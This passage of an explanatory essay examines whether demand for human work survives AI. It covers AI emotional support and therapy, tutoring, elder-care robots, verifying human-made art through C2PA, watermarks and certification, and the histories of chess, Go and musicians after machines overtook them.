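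A preference of around 58 to 42 when both replies are free is also fairly weak, and it could easily disappear if the human charged $100 an hour and the AI cost almost nothing.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference. Across three studies with 1,951 people, 63 to 76 percent said they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with AI than with a human stranger. On average, they expected the stranger to be more supportive but also more judgmental. The results probably differ because Wenger's participants received a single written reply, whereas Shi's expected a conversation, which gives a stranger more opportunity to judge them.

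In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with AI or a human, regardless of which they had chosen. Those who had asked for AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got AI mostly rated it about the same as a human conversation. The AI's messages to both groups were equally empathic, so the difference came from what people had wanted. People who asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected.

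Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stranger in a chat window is a poor proxy for a friend. The stranger is a better proxy for someone starting to provide paid care, since therapists are also strangers at the first appointment. Fear of judgment could therefore keep some people from seeking human care, even if they would value the relationship once they had it.

### How many people already turn to AI

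In a survey by Elon University and The Washington Post, 27 percent of American adults who use the internet said they turned to chatbots for personal, emotional or social matters (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). About half of these users said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. According to Век's *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026), the American Psychological Association found in October 2026 that 49 percent of AI users talked to AI as they would to a friend, and 47 percent used it for psychological support.

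People use AI this way, but more Americans think chatbots hurt than help those who use them for loneliness, depression or stress (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Pew Research Center).

Whether AI replaces human company is harder to establish. In the best study so far, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers asked some to discuss personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

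| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations with a chatbot made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a human. The group that had impersonal conversations hardly changed, so the cause was probably what people talked about rather than familiarity with the software. Far more people in every group still wanted a human than wanted AI. The answers describe intentions, so they do not show whether anyone called a friend less often. Fang and colleagues (2025) found in the same experiment that people who used the chatbot more also socialized less and were lonelier, but lonely people may have used it more.

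### Therapy

Trials of AI therapy have mostly tested whether it works, not whether people prefer it to human therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot called Therabot to adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and compared them with people on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group, who also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients usually report with human therapists. The trial shows that AI can help people who would otherwise get nothing, but not whether they would choose it over a human therapist if both were free.

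Many people seem to want both. In a survey of Australian adults, *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* found that 43 of 82 respondents would ideally use both, 22 only professionals and 16 only AI. Respondents praised AI for being free and immediate, and complained that professionals were expensive and appointments hard to get. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that affordability also mattered to whether university students intended to see a therapist. If people stay away because of cost, demand for human therapists could grow as people get richer, as Imas expects. But people want therapy partly to get better, and AI might meet that need first.

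Some users of Ash, an AI therapy app, preferred a human for reasons that have more to do with the relationship. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) quotes one who said that with the app "there's no risk there. No stakes." Another was more likely to do emotional homework after promising a human to do it. Others complained that the app was too positive or did not push them, which a better program could fix. Reactions to artificial sympathy also vary. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one person found the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought the chatbot's message was kind despite knowing that no one had written it.

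### Teaching

Two school trials of AI tutors had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning program, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

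The trials are consistent with the idea that children need a human teacher to make them learn, but the countries, the software and the students' starting points also differed, and neither trial compared the same tutor with and without a teacher. The Tennessee students may have ignored the tutor because they preferred to ask their teacher, because they found it dull, or because nobody made them use it.

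Even if the results in Sierra Leone depended entirely on teachers, that would show only that teachers are useful, since a better machine might be able to keep thirty children on task. To apply Imas's test, researchers would have to offer families two schools with equal results, one with human teachers and one without. Parents might pay much more for the first, since they also want someone who knows their child and whom the child can look up to. Parents have not yet faced this choice, because no school without teachers has produced equal results for most children.

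### Elder care

Nursing homes have used robots for years, though mostly simple ones. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some received Paro, some received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the disabled one, and it gave them more pleasure than usual care did. The trial shows that a machine can provide some comfort without using language or pretending to be human. But no group was given a human visitor for the same amount of time, so the trial cannot show whether residents would have preferred a person to the seal.

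Nursing homes still depend on people largely because robots cannot do the work. The anthropologist James Wright observed a Japanese home trying out robots and found that the robots made extra work for the staff, who soon gave up on a lifting machine because it was slow to move from room to room. Robots will have to work better before anyone can properly test the preference for a human carer.

The person who receives care also often isn't the one paying for it. A daughter may insist on human carers for her father because she would feel guilty leaving him with a machine, even if he enjoys its company. A government paying for thousands of residents may choose machines because they are cheaper, even if most residents would prefer a person. The number of carers who keep their jobs will therefore depend on budgets and relatives' feelings as well as on what old people want.

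### Friends and family

Most human care is unpaid. In *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, 김 (2026) reports that among 1,110 young South Korean jobseekers, 31 percent said that if they had a problem they would turn first to a friend, 26 percent to AI, 18 percent to family, 13 percent to a partner and only 4 percent to a professional counselor. For these young people, AI competes far more with friends and relatives than with paid workers.

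That makes jobs a poor measure of how much people still matter to one another. If everyone who now confides in a friend switched to a chatbot, no one would lose wages, but people would be less important in each other's lives. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this as well as about employment, and imagine AI companions as romantic partners, advisers, therapists and coworkers.

Strong friendships and families could also survive without supporting any paid work. People who lost their jobs to machines would have more time to look after their parents and sit with friends, and might need less paid help. They would remain central to one another, as a grandmother is when her family asks her opinion before every big decision. But her influence doesn't extend beyond the family, so it would not give her the leverage over a government that an essential worker has.

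### Children who grow up with AI companions

Today's adults learned to want human company before AI could offer an alternative. Children who can confide in a patient AI from an early age might want human company less. For example, Yuan suggests that friends who disagree or take hours to answer might come to seem inadequate beside a companion that is always available. People of different ages rate AI pictures differently, so tastes in art may already be changing between generations.

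Many young people already use AI for company. Festor and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33 percent had an AI companion, according to the 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Since only about 7 percent lacked such a friendship, at least 26 percent must have had both, or nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. For most of them, the companion has not replaced every close friend, though it may have taken some of the time they would have spent with friends.

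*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that the same survey linked young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits. Growing up with AI also doesn't seem to make people enthusiastic about it. Among Americans, young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them and for society (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

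None of this shows what children raised with AI companions will want as adults. A child who was five when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is nine now, so nobody could have followed such children into adulthood yet. Even a long study would struggle to separate the effects of AI companions from those of home life, because children who are lonely or have busy parents may use the companions more.

The closest evidence comes from adults. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70 percent of people who had just talked to AI said they would choose it next time. Among those who had just talked to a human stranger, 54 percent said they would choose a human, including many who had originally asked for AI. If children respond the same way, their wish for human company may depend less on whether they have an AI companion than on how much time other people spend with them.

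## Can buyers tell human work from AI work?

People usually know whether the friend they confide in is human, but someone who buys a print or a novel often has only the seller's word that a person made it. Human makers can earn a premium for their work only if buyers can trust that word.

Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a print if they were certain a person had drawn it, and $10 for one made by AI. Honest illustrators need $25 a print to stay in business. If half the prints labeled "human-made" are fakes that nobody can spot, buyers will pay only $20 for a labeled print, the average of $30 and $10. Illustrators would lose $5 on each print at that price, so they stop selling. Only fakes remain, and the price falls to $10, even though buyers would have paid $30 for a print they were certain a person had drawn.

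The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the example of used cars. People who buy a bad car find out when the engine fails, but a reader may never learn that an AI wrote her favorite novel. A dishonest seller therefore has little to fear from disappointed customers.

The illustrators could stay in business even if some labeled prints were fake. If a fraction q of labeled prints is genuine, buyers will pay 10 + 20q dollars, which reaches the $25 the illustrators need when q is three-quarters. They could also stay in business by proving that their prints are genuine, if the proof costs no more than $5 a print, because they could then charge the full $30.

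### Judging by eye and ear

Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's game market could not tell which games people had designed, and pictures seem only a little easier. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in the fall of 2024. In the test, 11,123 people judged who had made each of 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI. They were right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They attributed the human pictures to humans 63 percent of the time and the AI pictures to humans 42 percent of the time.

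That much skill would not save the illustrators. If half the labeled prints were fake and a buyer chose only those that looked human-made to her, 40 percent of her purchases would still be fakes. Each print she chose would be worth $22 to her, which is $3 too little.

People were especially likely to think a human had made the picture they liked best. Among those whose favorite was an AI picture, 68 percent thought a human had made it, compared with 46 percent of other people who judged the same pictures. Chen and colleagues found that being someone's favorite raised the chance that the person would answer "human" by 22.1 percentage points, after adjusting for how human each picture looked in general and how readily each person gave that answer. The effect appeared for all 50 pictures and was about equally strong for human and AI work.

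People may treat their own pleasure as a sign that a human made a picture, or they may enjoy a picture more because they already think a human made it. The test could not separate these explanations because people named their favorite after making all their guesses. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing whether a human or AI had written each one. For each extra point people gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. But they rated poems by ChatGPT 3.5, which writes far worse than current models, above those by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson, and only 47.3 percent of their guesses were correct.

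Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80 percent of those believed a human had made it. This group was still the most accurate overall at telling AI pictures from human ones, at 63.9 percent. The participants were all readers of one blog, and the organizer had removed AI images with obvious defects, so the results may not hold for ordinary shoppers looking at ordinary AI pictures.

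If shoppers behave the same way, the market might not collapse as it does in the example, where buyers know that half the prints are fake. Shoppers might keep paying close to $30 for the prints they love, confident that a human drew them. Honest illustrators could stay in business but would lose sales to the best fakes.

Listeners did even worse in an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, commissioned by the music streaming service Deezer (2025). Given two AI songs and one human song, 97 percent could not tell which were which. If passing meant getting all three right, only 3 percent passed, whereas tossing a coin for each song would have produced a pass rate of 12.5 percent, so the AI songs may have sounded more human than the real one. Three songs are too few to show how well people would do with music in general, and Deezer licenses software for detecting AI music, so it benefits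 if people think listeners need help.

### Why AI songs get so few plays

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and at that rate genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

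This is limited evidence that people do not want AI music, because Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners rarely come across them. The comparison with uploads also exaggerates the gap, because each day's uploads compete for plays with decades of recorded music, and most new songs by humans find few listeners too. Many of the AI tracks exist only to collect royalties from fake plays. Both figures also leave out AI tracks that Deezer's software misses. According to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025), Deezer's head of research acknowledges that the software recognizes songs only from certain tools and that uploaders can get around it.

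Listeners play AI music when nobody tells them what it is. AI bands on Spotify have drawn millions of streams without disclosing how they made their songs, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no such tracks. The two figures describe different groups, and one track was enough to be counted in the 57 percent, but many people are probably keeping AI songs without knowing it.

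Taste still plays some part, since 41 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to let them do so by the end of 2026. The number who turn the filter on will be better evidence of their preferences than the survey, though it won't show what they would pay. For now, AI music's low share of streams mostly reflects Deezer's recommendations and uploaders' aims, so it is weak evidence that listeners reject AI songs when they hear them.

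### Signed files and watermarks

Since buyers cannot rely on their own judgment, sellers need some other proof, such as a signed record of where a file came from. Under C2PA, an open industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a note to a file about how someone made or changed it, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. According to 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, people first hoped the standard would expose fakes, but its main use now is to prove that footage is real, because AI can produce fakes that nobody can tell from real footage.

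An honest photographer needs records of how a file was made, but these are easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or converting a file can strip them out, so a missing record proves nothing. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was still uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Even an intact record covers only what happened to the file. An illustrator could trace an AI picture by hand in a drawing program and get a genuine record of every stroke. The records can also expose people. Masnick (2026) relays a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary maker who sends footage to reporters anonymously, without realizing that her software may have attached details that identify her.

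Watermarks identify AI work rather than human work. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method for its AI model, Claude. At many points in a sentence, several words would do equally well, and a random number normally determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it, which leaves a pattern that readers cannot notice but anyone with the key can test for. Short passages contain too few choices for a reliable test, and a thorough rewrite removes the pattern. A positive result also cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

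A test for Claude's watermark does little to help a novelist show that she wrote her own book. If the test finds no watermark, the text could still have come from another company's model or one that doesn't watermark its text. Ordinary readers also can't run the test, because Anthropic limits the detector to selected organizations such as regulators, news media and researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

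Watermarks are spreading because European law now requires them. Since August 2, 2026, companies that offer AI systems have had to mark their output in a form that software can read, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and the law behind it. For systems already on the market, the requirement began on December 2. Visible labels are compulsory in far fewer cases. The European Commission lists deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which leaves out an ordinary AI-written novel. Public-interest text also needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

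### Promises, films and being there

Authors can also vouch for their own work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, lets authors put a trademarked seal on a book after declaring that a human wrote the text. It opened this *Human Authored Certification* to nonmembers in March 2026 for $10 a title. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

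The Authors Guild checks authors' identities, which makes it harder to invent a fictitious novelist, but it relies on authors to be honest about how they wrote the book. The fee does not deter liars, since they pay no more than anyone else. In the example of the prints, a seller who passes off 1,000 AI prints as human work gains $20,000. If she has a 5 percent chance of exposure, lying is worthwhile unless she expects to lose more than $400,000 if caught. A famous author might lose that much if her reputation were ruined, but an unknown seller could start again under a relative's name.

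A maker can film herself at work, and many of the people Sultana and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of evidence. But AI can now generate such films, so buyers also need proof that the film is real, perhaps from a camera that digitally signs its footage. Even a real film can mislead. For example, a poet filmed writing a page by hand may have memorized the text from a chatbot.

Physical presence is much harder to fake. Wedding guests can see that the band is human, and patients can see that their nurse is. But presence does not show whether a person used AI. The band may be playing a song written by AI, and chess organizers search players for hidden devices because even spectators at the board cannot see where a move came from. A video call is weaker evidence that a therapist is human than a meeting in person, because AI can imitate a face and a voice.

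Lack of proof therefore threatens authors, illustrators and recording artists much more than it threatens carers and live performers. It also favors makers whom buyers already know. McGurk and Khachaturov expect rich buyers to rely at first on personal acquaintance and direct commissions. Most people cannot visit a maker's studio, so as fakes improve, certification bodies and trusted brokers would have to check for them.

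### Verification as a service to workers

McGurk and Khachaturov argue that governments should treat such checks as *labor infrastructure*, a system that workers need in order to earn a living, instead of a luxury label for consumers. They reason that if buyers pay extra only for verified human work, whoever controls verification decides which workers can collect the extra money. If one platform issued the only certificate that buyers of the prints trusted, it could charge illustrators almost $5 a print, and they would have to accept because they could not stay in business without the certificate.

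To prevent this, McGurk and Khachaturov want workers to be able to move their verified records between platforms. The records would state each person's role in the work, such as author, reviewer or the person accountable for mistakes. Independent auditors would examine any system that scored workers on how human they seemed, since such a system could discriminate against some people or reward them for acting in ways the platform happens to recognize. Workers would help design and govern the system, and poorer workers, such as migrant carers, would need affordable access.

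The main difficulty is surveillance. An employer could record a writer's every keystroke or a carer's facial expressions in the name of proving that a human did the work. McGurk and Khachaturov would collect only the minimum needed to support each claim and would forbid monitoring emotions. This protects workers but makes cheating easier, because a short statement about who wrote a book is much less convincing than a year of drafts. Their rules would keep a good system of proof fair, but they would not prove who did the work.

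### How much help from AI is too much?

All these checks depend on people agreeing about what counts as human work, but most creative work may soon be made by people and AI together. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, that found 86 percent of 16,000 creators used generative AI.

The Authors Guild lets authors who use its human-authorship seal turn to AI for research, brainstorming and outlining, but not to generate text. It accepts AI editing only if the changes are trivial. So a novelist could take her whole plot from a chatbot and keep the seal, while one who invented everything herself but let AI make more than trivial changes to her sentences would lose it. Readers who value a writer's imagination might prefer the second book.

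Music listeners also distinguish between AI assistance and full AI generation. In the Deezer survey, 45 percent found it acceptable for their favorite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, and 54 percent found it unacceptable for that artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement. But 80 percent wanted labels on both AI-assisted and fully AI-generated music, so people who tolerate some AI help may still want to be told about it.

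No single body decides what counts as AI-made. In January 2026 the music store Bandcamp banned AI music, while the games store Steam clarified what counts as AI in a game and then had to clarify it again. US courts have ruled that copyright covers only art created by humans, and that ruling still stands (Somers 2026). Creatives Unite's *Brussels Tightens AI Labelling Rules as Deadline Looms for Tech Industry* reports that the experts drafting the European code dropped a proposed distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. Masnick objects that a label recording only that someone used AI groups people who use it to deceive with disabled writers and people working in a second language.

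McGurk and Khachaturov suggest asking whether the human contribution is what the buyer is paying for, a standard they call *constitutive human presence*. A therapist who lets AI write up her notes meets the standard, because her client is paying for her attention. If AI chooses her replies, she fails it, even though she says every word herself. The standard fits people's reasons for wanting a human, but the result depends on the buyer, since one may buy a song for its lyrics and another for the voice.

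Many buyers may not distinguish between a little AI involvement and a lot. McGurk and Khachaturov report that in Mandel and Imas's art auctions, even minimal AI involvement disproportionately lowered what people would pay, as if human origin were all or nothing. An illustrator who used AI only to tidy a background could therefore lose much of the premium for human-made work by admitting it. She has good reason not to disclose it, since buyers would probably never find out.

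## Chess, Go and live music after machines overtook the performers

Machines have played chess better than people for almost thirty years, and musicians have competed with automatic pianos and records for more than a century. These histories show how audiences respond over decades when a machine can perform as well as a person.

### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3.5 points to 2.5. He accused IBM's team of secretly helping the machine with some moves. Leykekhman (2026), in *Lessons from Chess*, thinks the defeat was probably premature based on playing strength alone, but that humans were no match for computers ten years later. Many people predicted that chess would die. Deep Blue never played again, and IBM dismantled it.

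Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. *Chess_db* (2026) rates the program Stockfish at about 3645, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player rated d points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. At his peak rating, Carlsen should therefore score about 0.012 points per game against Stockfish, equivalent to one draw in every forty games and no wins. This is only a rough estimate, because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

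People play more chess than ever. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million just over three years later, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Membership includes everyone who ever opened an account, so daily use is a better measure. *The Board Report* (2026), from the same company, gives an average of 9.7 million users a day in the first three months of 2026, up almost 18 percent in a year. They played 2.6 billion games in those three months.

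Most of these people are amateurs playing each other, which employs only the staff who run the site. Chess.com had 668 staff. The professional game is small. If the 2026 title match goes to a tie-break, FIDE will pay the winner $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million, but few players ever earn that much. According to Firstpost (2025), the 2025 World Cup had a prize fund of $2 million, with $120,000 for the winner and $3,500 for players knocked out in the first round. A player who earned $3,500 every month would make $42,000 a year before paying for travel, and the World Cup is held only every other year.

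Teaching offers steadier work. The best players often charge more than $100 an hour for lessons, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*. There is no reliable count of how many people make a living playing or teaching chess, so the game's popularity doesn't show that its professionals are doing better than in 1997.

### Who watches people, and who watches engines

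The 2021 world chess championship drew up to 613,000 online viewers at once and 12.6 million hours of viewing, and the 2023 match drew over 11 million hours, according to Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren to draw interest in the millions* (2024). Even the tournament that chose the 2024 challenger drew 3.9 million hours, according to Stream Hatchet's *Chess streaming proves its staying power with the Candidates Tournament 2024* (2024).

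Engines have their own championship, which anyone can watch free online. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* reports that about 229,000 users viewed the season's opening stage over 24 days, 83 percent more than the season before. The organizers counted visitors rather than hours, and the season took place several years before the human matches, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if every visitor had stayed for five hours, the total would still have been less than a tenth of the hours people spent watching the 2021 match.

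The New Atlantis describes how, in November 2018, the chess world followed Carlsen's title defense in London while engines played a continuous series of online tournaments. The engines played better chess, but people still watched Carlsen and his challenger, Fabiano Caruana, draw all twelve of their regular games.

However, a contest between humans does not automatically attract the general public. Leykekhman writes that very few people outside India, Uzbekistan and the chess community could name the two players in the 2026 match. Title matches between 1972 and 2000 attracted much wider attention, largely because of the Cold War. Bobby Fischer was an American taking on the Soviet chess establishment, and Viktor Korchnoi had defected from it. Spectators cared about what the players represented as well as the fact that they were human.

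### Why human chess survived

Leykekhman observes that however many games people play, chess will never supply a foundation for quantum mechanics or anything else of value to other fields. A stronger player can therefore sell only stronger chess, and most spectators need help to tell a superb move from an excellent one. They can, however, follow a person under pressure. Edmonds (2018), in *Escaping checkmate*, describes fans who still want to see flawed humans compete.

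Engines have made human chess easier to watch. The official broadcast of the 2026 World Championship match combines human commentators with AI predictions of the next move and estimates of each player's chance of winning, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). A beginner can see that the champion has blundered, perhaps before the champion does. Before engines, only grandmasters could explain such a position, and they were often wrong.

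Players also depend on engines, which *Mixture of Masters* (2026) calls virtually indispensable for training and preparation. It reports a concern among players that this reliance is making everyone's style more alike. Reliance on engines has also led to a great many draws at the top level. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that grandmasters now deliberately play moves that engines rate as inferior, because opponents who have trained with an engine won't have prepared for them.

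Organizers have also changed the competitions. In the 2026 title match, the players may not agree to a draw before Black's 40th move. Faster games, in which tired players make more mistakes, have become more common. In 2024, FIDE added a knockout stage to its world championship in blitz, the fastest form, according to its *Changes to the World Rapid & Blitz format* (2025).

All this depends on keeping engines away from the board. Players in the title match must arrive at least ten minutes early for a security check. The chief arbiter must be able to see their rest area, and players need permission and an arbiter's escort to leave the venue during a game. Breaking these rules can cost up to $10,000. Suspicion alone can do damage. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann denied ever cheating in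 an in-person game, and the dispute dominated chess for months.

Chess is still far easier to police than writing, because the players sit in one room for a few hours, under a governing body that can search and ban them.

### The rise and fall of human-plus-engine teams

For a while, teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, played the best chess. They outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024). Centaur players said they could recognize where their own judgment was better than the program's, even though the program was the stronger player overall.

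Correspondence chess, whose players take days over each move and are allowed to use engines, shows what happened next. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He used to win games by finding good moves that the engines of the time could not find. In 2017, for example, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that at first appears to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks then arrived. Hans Berliner had won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, but Edwards won his by a margin of two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

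In another game of that final, he maneuvered his pieces for 37 moves until his opponent pushed one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

The next championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and ten players shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all of which resulted from the death of one player, a former world champion.

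*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a human partner can become a source of errors in choosing moves yet remain useful for setting goals or choosing tools. It also warns that a person playing better with an engine's help does not show that the pair is better than the engine alone. This distinction matters outside chess because many companies now hope to keep workers on to direct AI systems. In chess, that role lasted only as long as the human improved the result, while competition between humans lasted because the rules banned help from engines.

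### Go after AlphaGo

The best human players of Go, the East Asian board game in which players surround territory with stones, were stronger than machines until 2016. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Go players felt some sadness, but most reacted positively and were enthusiastic about the program's new style of play, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

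Go players learned from AI. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human play improved after AlphaGo as players broke away from traditional strategies.

Lee retired in 2019, at 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, he could never beat AI. People would still have paid to watch him, but demand for human work is no use to a worker who no longer sees the point of it. Most professionals kept playing, though, and younger ones have taken the titles.

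There is little evidence on what Go professionals earn. One of the richest tournaments, the Ing Cup, paid its winner $400,000 when it began in 1988 and the same in 2024, though inflation had more than halved the prize's value by then. Most of that loss came before AlphaGo, so the program can't be the main cause. Go, like chess, has a problem with cheating. In 2020 the Korean authorities suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game.

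### Player pianos and canned music

Chess players who lose to engines can still earn money from people who want to watch them compete. Musicians usually aren't competing when they perform, and they have had mixed success against machines.

In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that music-playing machines would make children indifferent to practice, and a 1909 advertisement for player pianos promised music "without the least preparatory study". Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* concludes that the worst predictions did not fully come true. Concert pianists and music teachers kept their work, other people found jobs recording performances and punching the paper rolls, and the young Duke Ellington and Fats Waller used player pianos to practice. Composers fared worse at first, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a piano roll was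 part of a machine rather than a copy of the music. Congress changed the law a year later so that composers received royalties.

Radio and better records, not pianists, drove the player piano out of American homes in the 1920s by supplying a greater variety of music for less money and effort. The player piano's near disappearance is therefore weaker evidence of people's love of pianists than it seems. The bar and hotel pianists Ozimek mentions are better evidence, because they have kept their work while competing with recordings.

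Cinema musicians, by contrast, lost work to recordings. In the silent era, theaters hired pianists, organists and whole orchestras to accompany films. *The Jazz Singer*, released in 1927, brought synchronized recorded music to a full-length film. According to the musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians, about 22,000 theater jobs disappeared within three years, and soundtracks created only a few hundred new ones.

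EIG recounts that the musicians founded the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a campaign against "canned music". The campaign asked moviegoers to insist on human performers, but they kept buying tickets to sound films. They had come for the film, and a recorded orchestra probably accompanied it better than a small-town theater's pianist did. The union had more success in 1942, when it withheld its members' work from the record companies instead of appealing to the public.

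Some dance groups have switched to recorded music, while others have kept live bands. Square dancing boomed in the United States in the late 1940s partly because a caller with a record player no longer needed a band. In contra dancing, a related folk dance that revived in the 1970s, organizers generally insist on live musicians because they want the players to be part of the community, though a good recording might serve the dancers just as well. The custom keeps musicians playing, but it survives because organizers choose to uphold it, and dances that did without bands could spread faster.

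### Are there more musicians or fewer?

Ozimek reports that more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader commented on EIG's essay that the number of musicians in Ozimek's chart had grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population had grown more than four and a half times.

Census figures broadly support the reader. The population grew from 76.2 million in 1900 to 331.4 million in 2020 and has since reached about 340 million, 4.5 times the 1900 figure. If the number of musicians grew by a factor of 2.5 over the same period, there are now about 44 percent fewer per person. The 1900 census counted about 92,000 musicians and music teachers, or one for every 830 people. Ozimek's figure of 200,000 works out to one for every 1,700, about half as many per person.

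The decline among performers may be smaller than this, because the old figure includes music teachers, while Ozimek describes the modern one as covering musicians and composers. But only a very large error could turn the decline into growth. The United States has a record number of musicians, even though an American is much less likely to be one than in 1900.

The commenters then argued about what this means for the claim that people buy more goods and services with a human touch as they get richer. One wrote that Americans are many times richer than in 1900 but employ fewer musicians per person, so live music looks like something people buy less of as their incomes rise. Another answered that richer people buy more live music than poorer people at any given time, and that new technology caused the decline.

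The second commenter is right about incomes, but his answer doesn't help the optimists much, because if records and radio could outweigh a century of rising incomes, AI could too. The first commenter also observed that aristocrats used to employ musicians full-time, as Bach's patrons did, and he could not think of a billionaire who employs a composer today. However, one reader had heard from musician friends that private concerts for wealthy people can make the difference between part-time and full-time work.

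### What kind of work these cases resemble

The same pianist could lose a job in a cinema but keep one in a hotel bar, because bar guests enjoyed having someone there to play, while cinema audiences accepted any source of music for the film. Most work is like the cinema job, because customers are paying for the result. Music includes both kinds of work. Christopher White, a music theorist quoted by Scientific American, suspects that AI could make live performance more appealing, but expects most jobs writing advertising jingles and podcast themes to disappear.

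These are also small occupations. Ozimek's figure of 200,000 musicians is about one in 800 American workers, and there are far fewer professional chess players. Chess kept its audience, but it did not have to provide jobs for millions of people displaced from other work.

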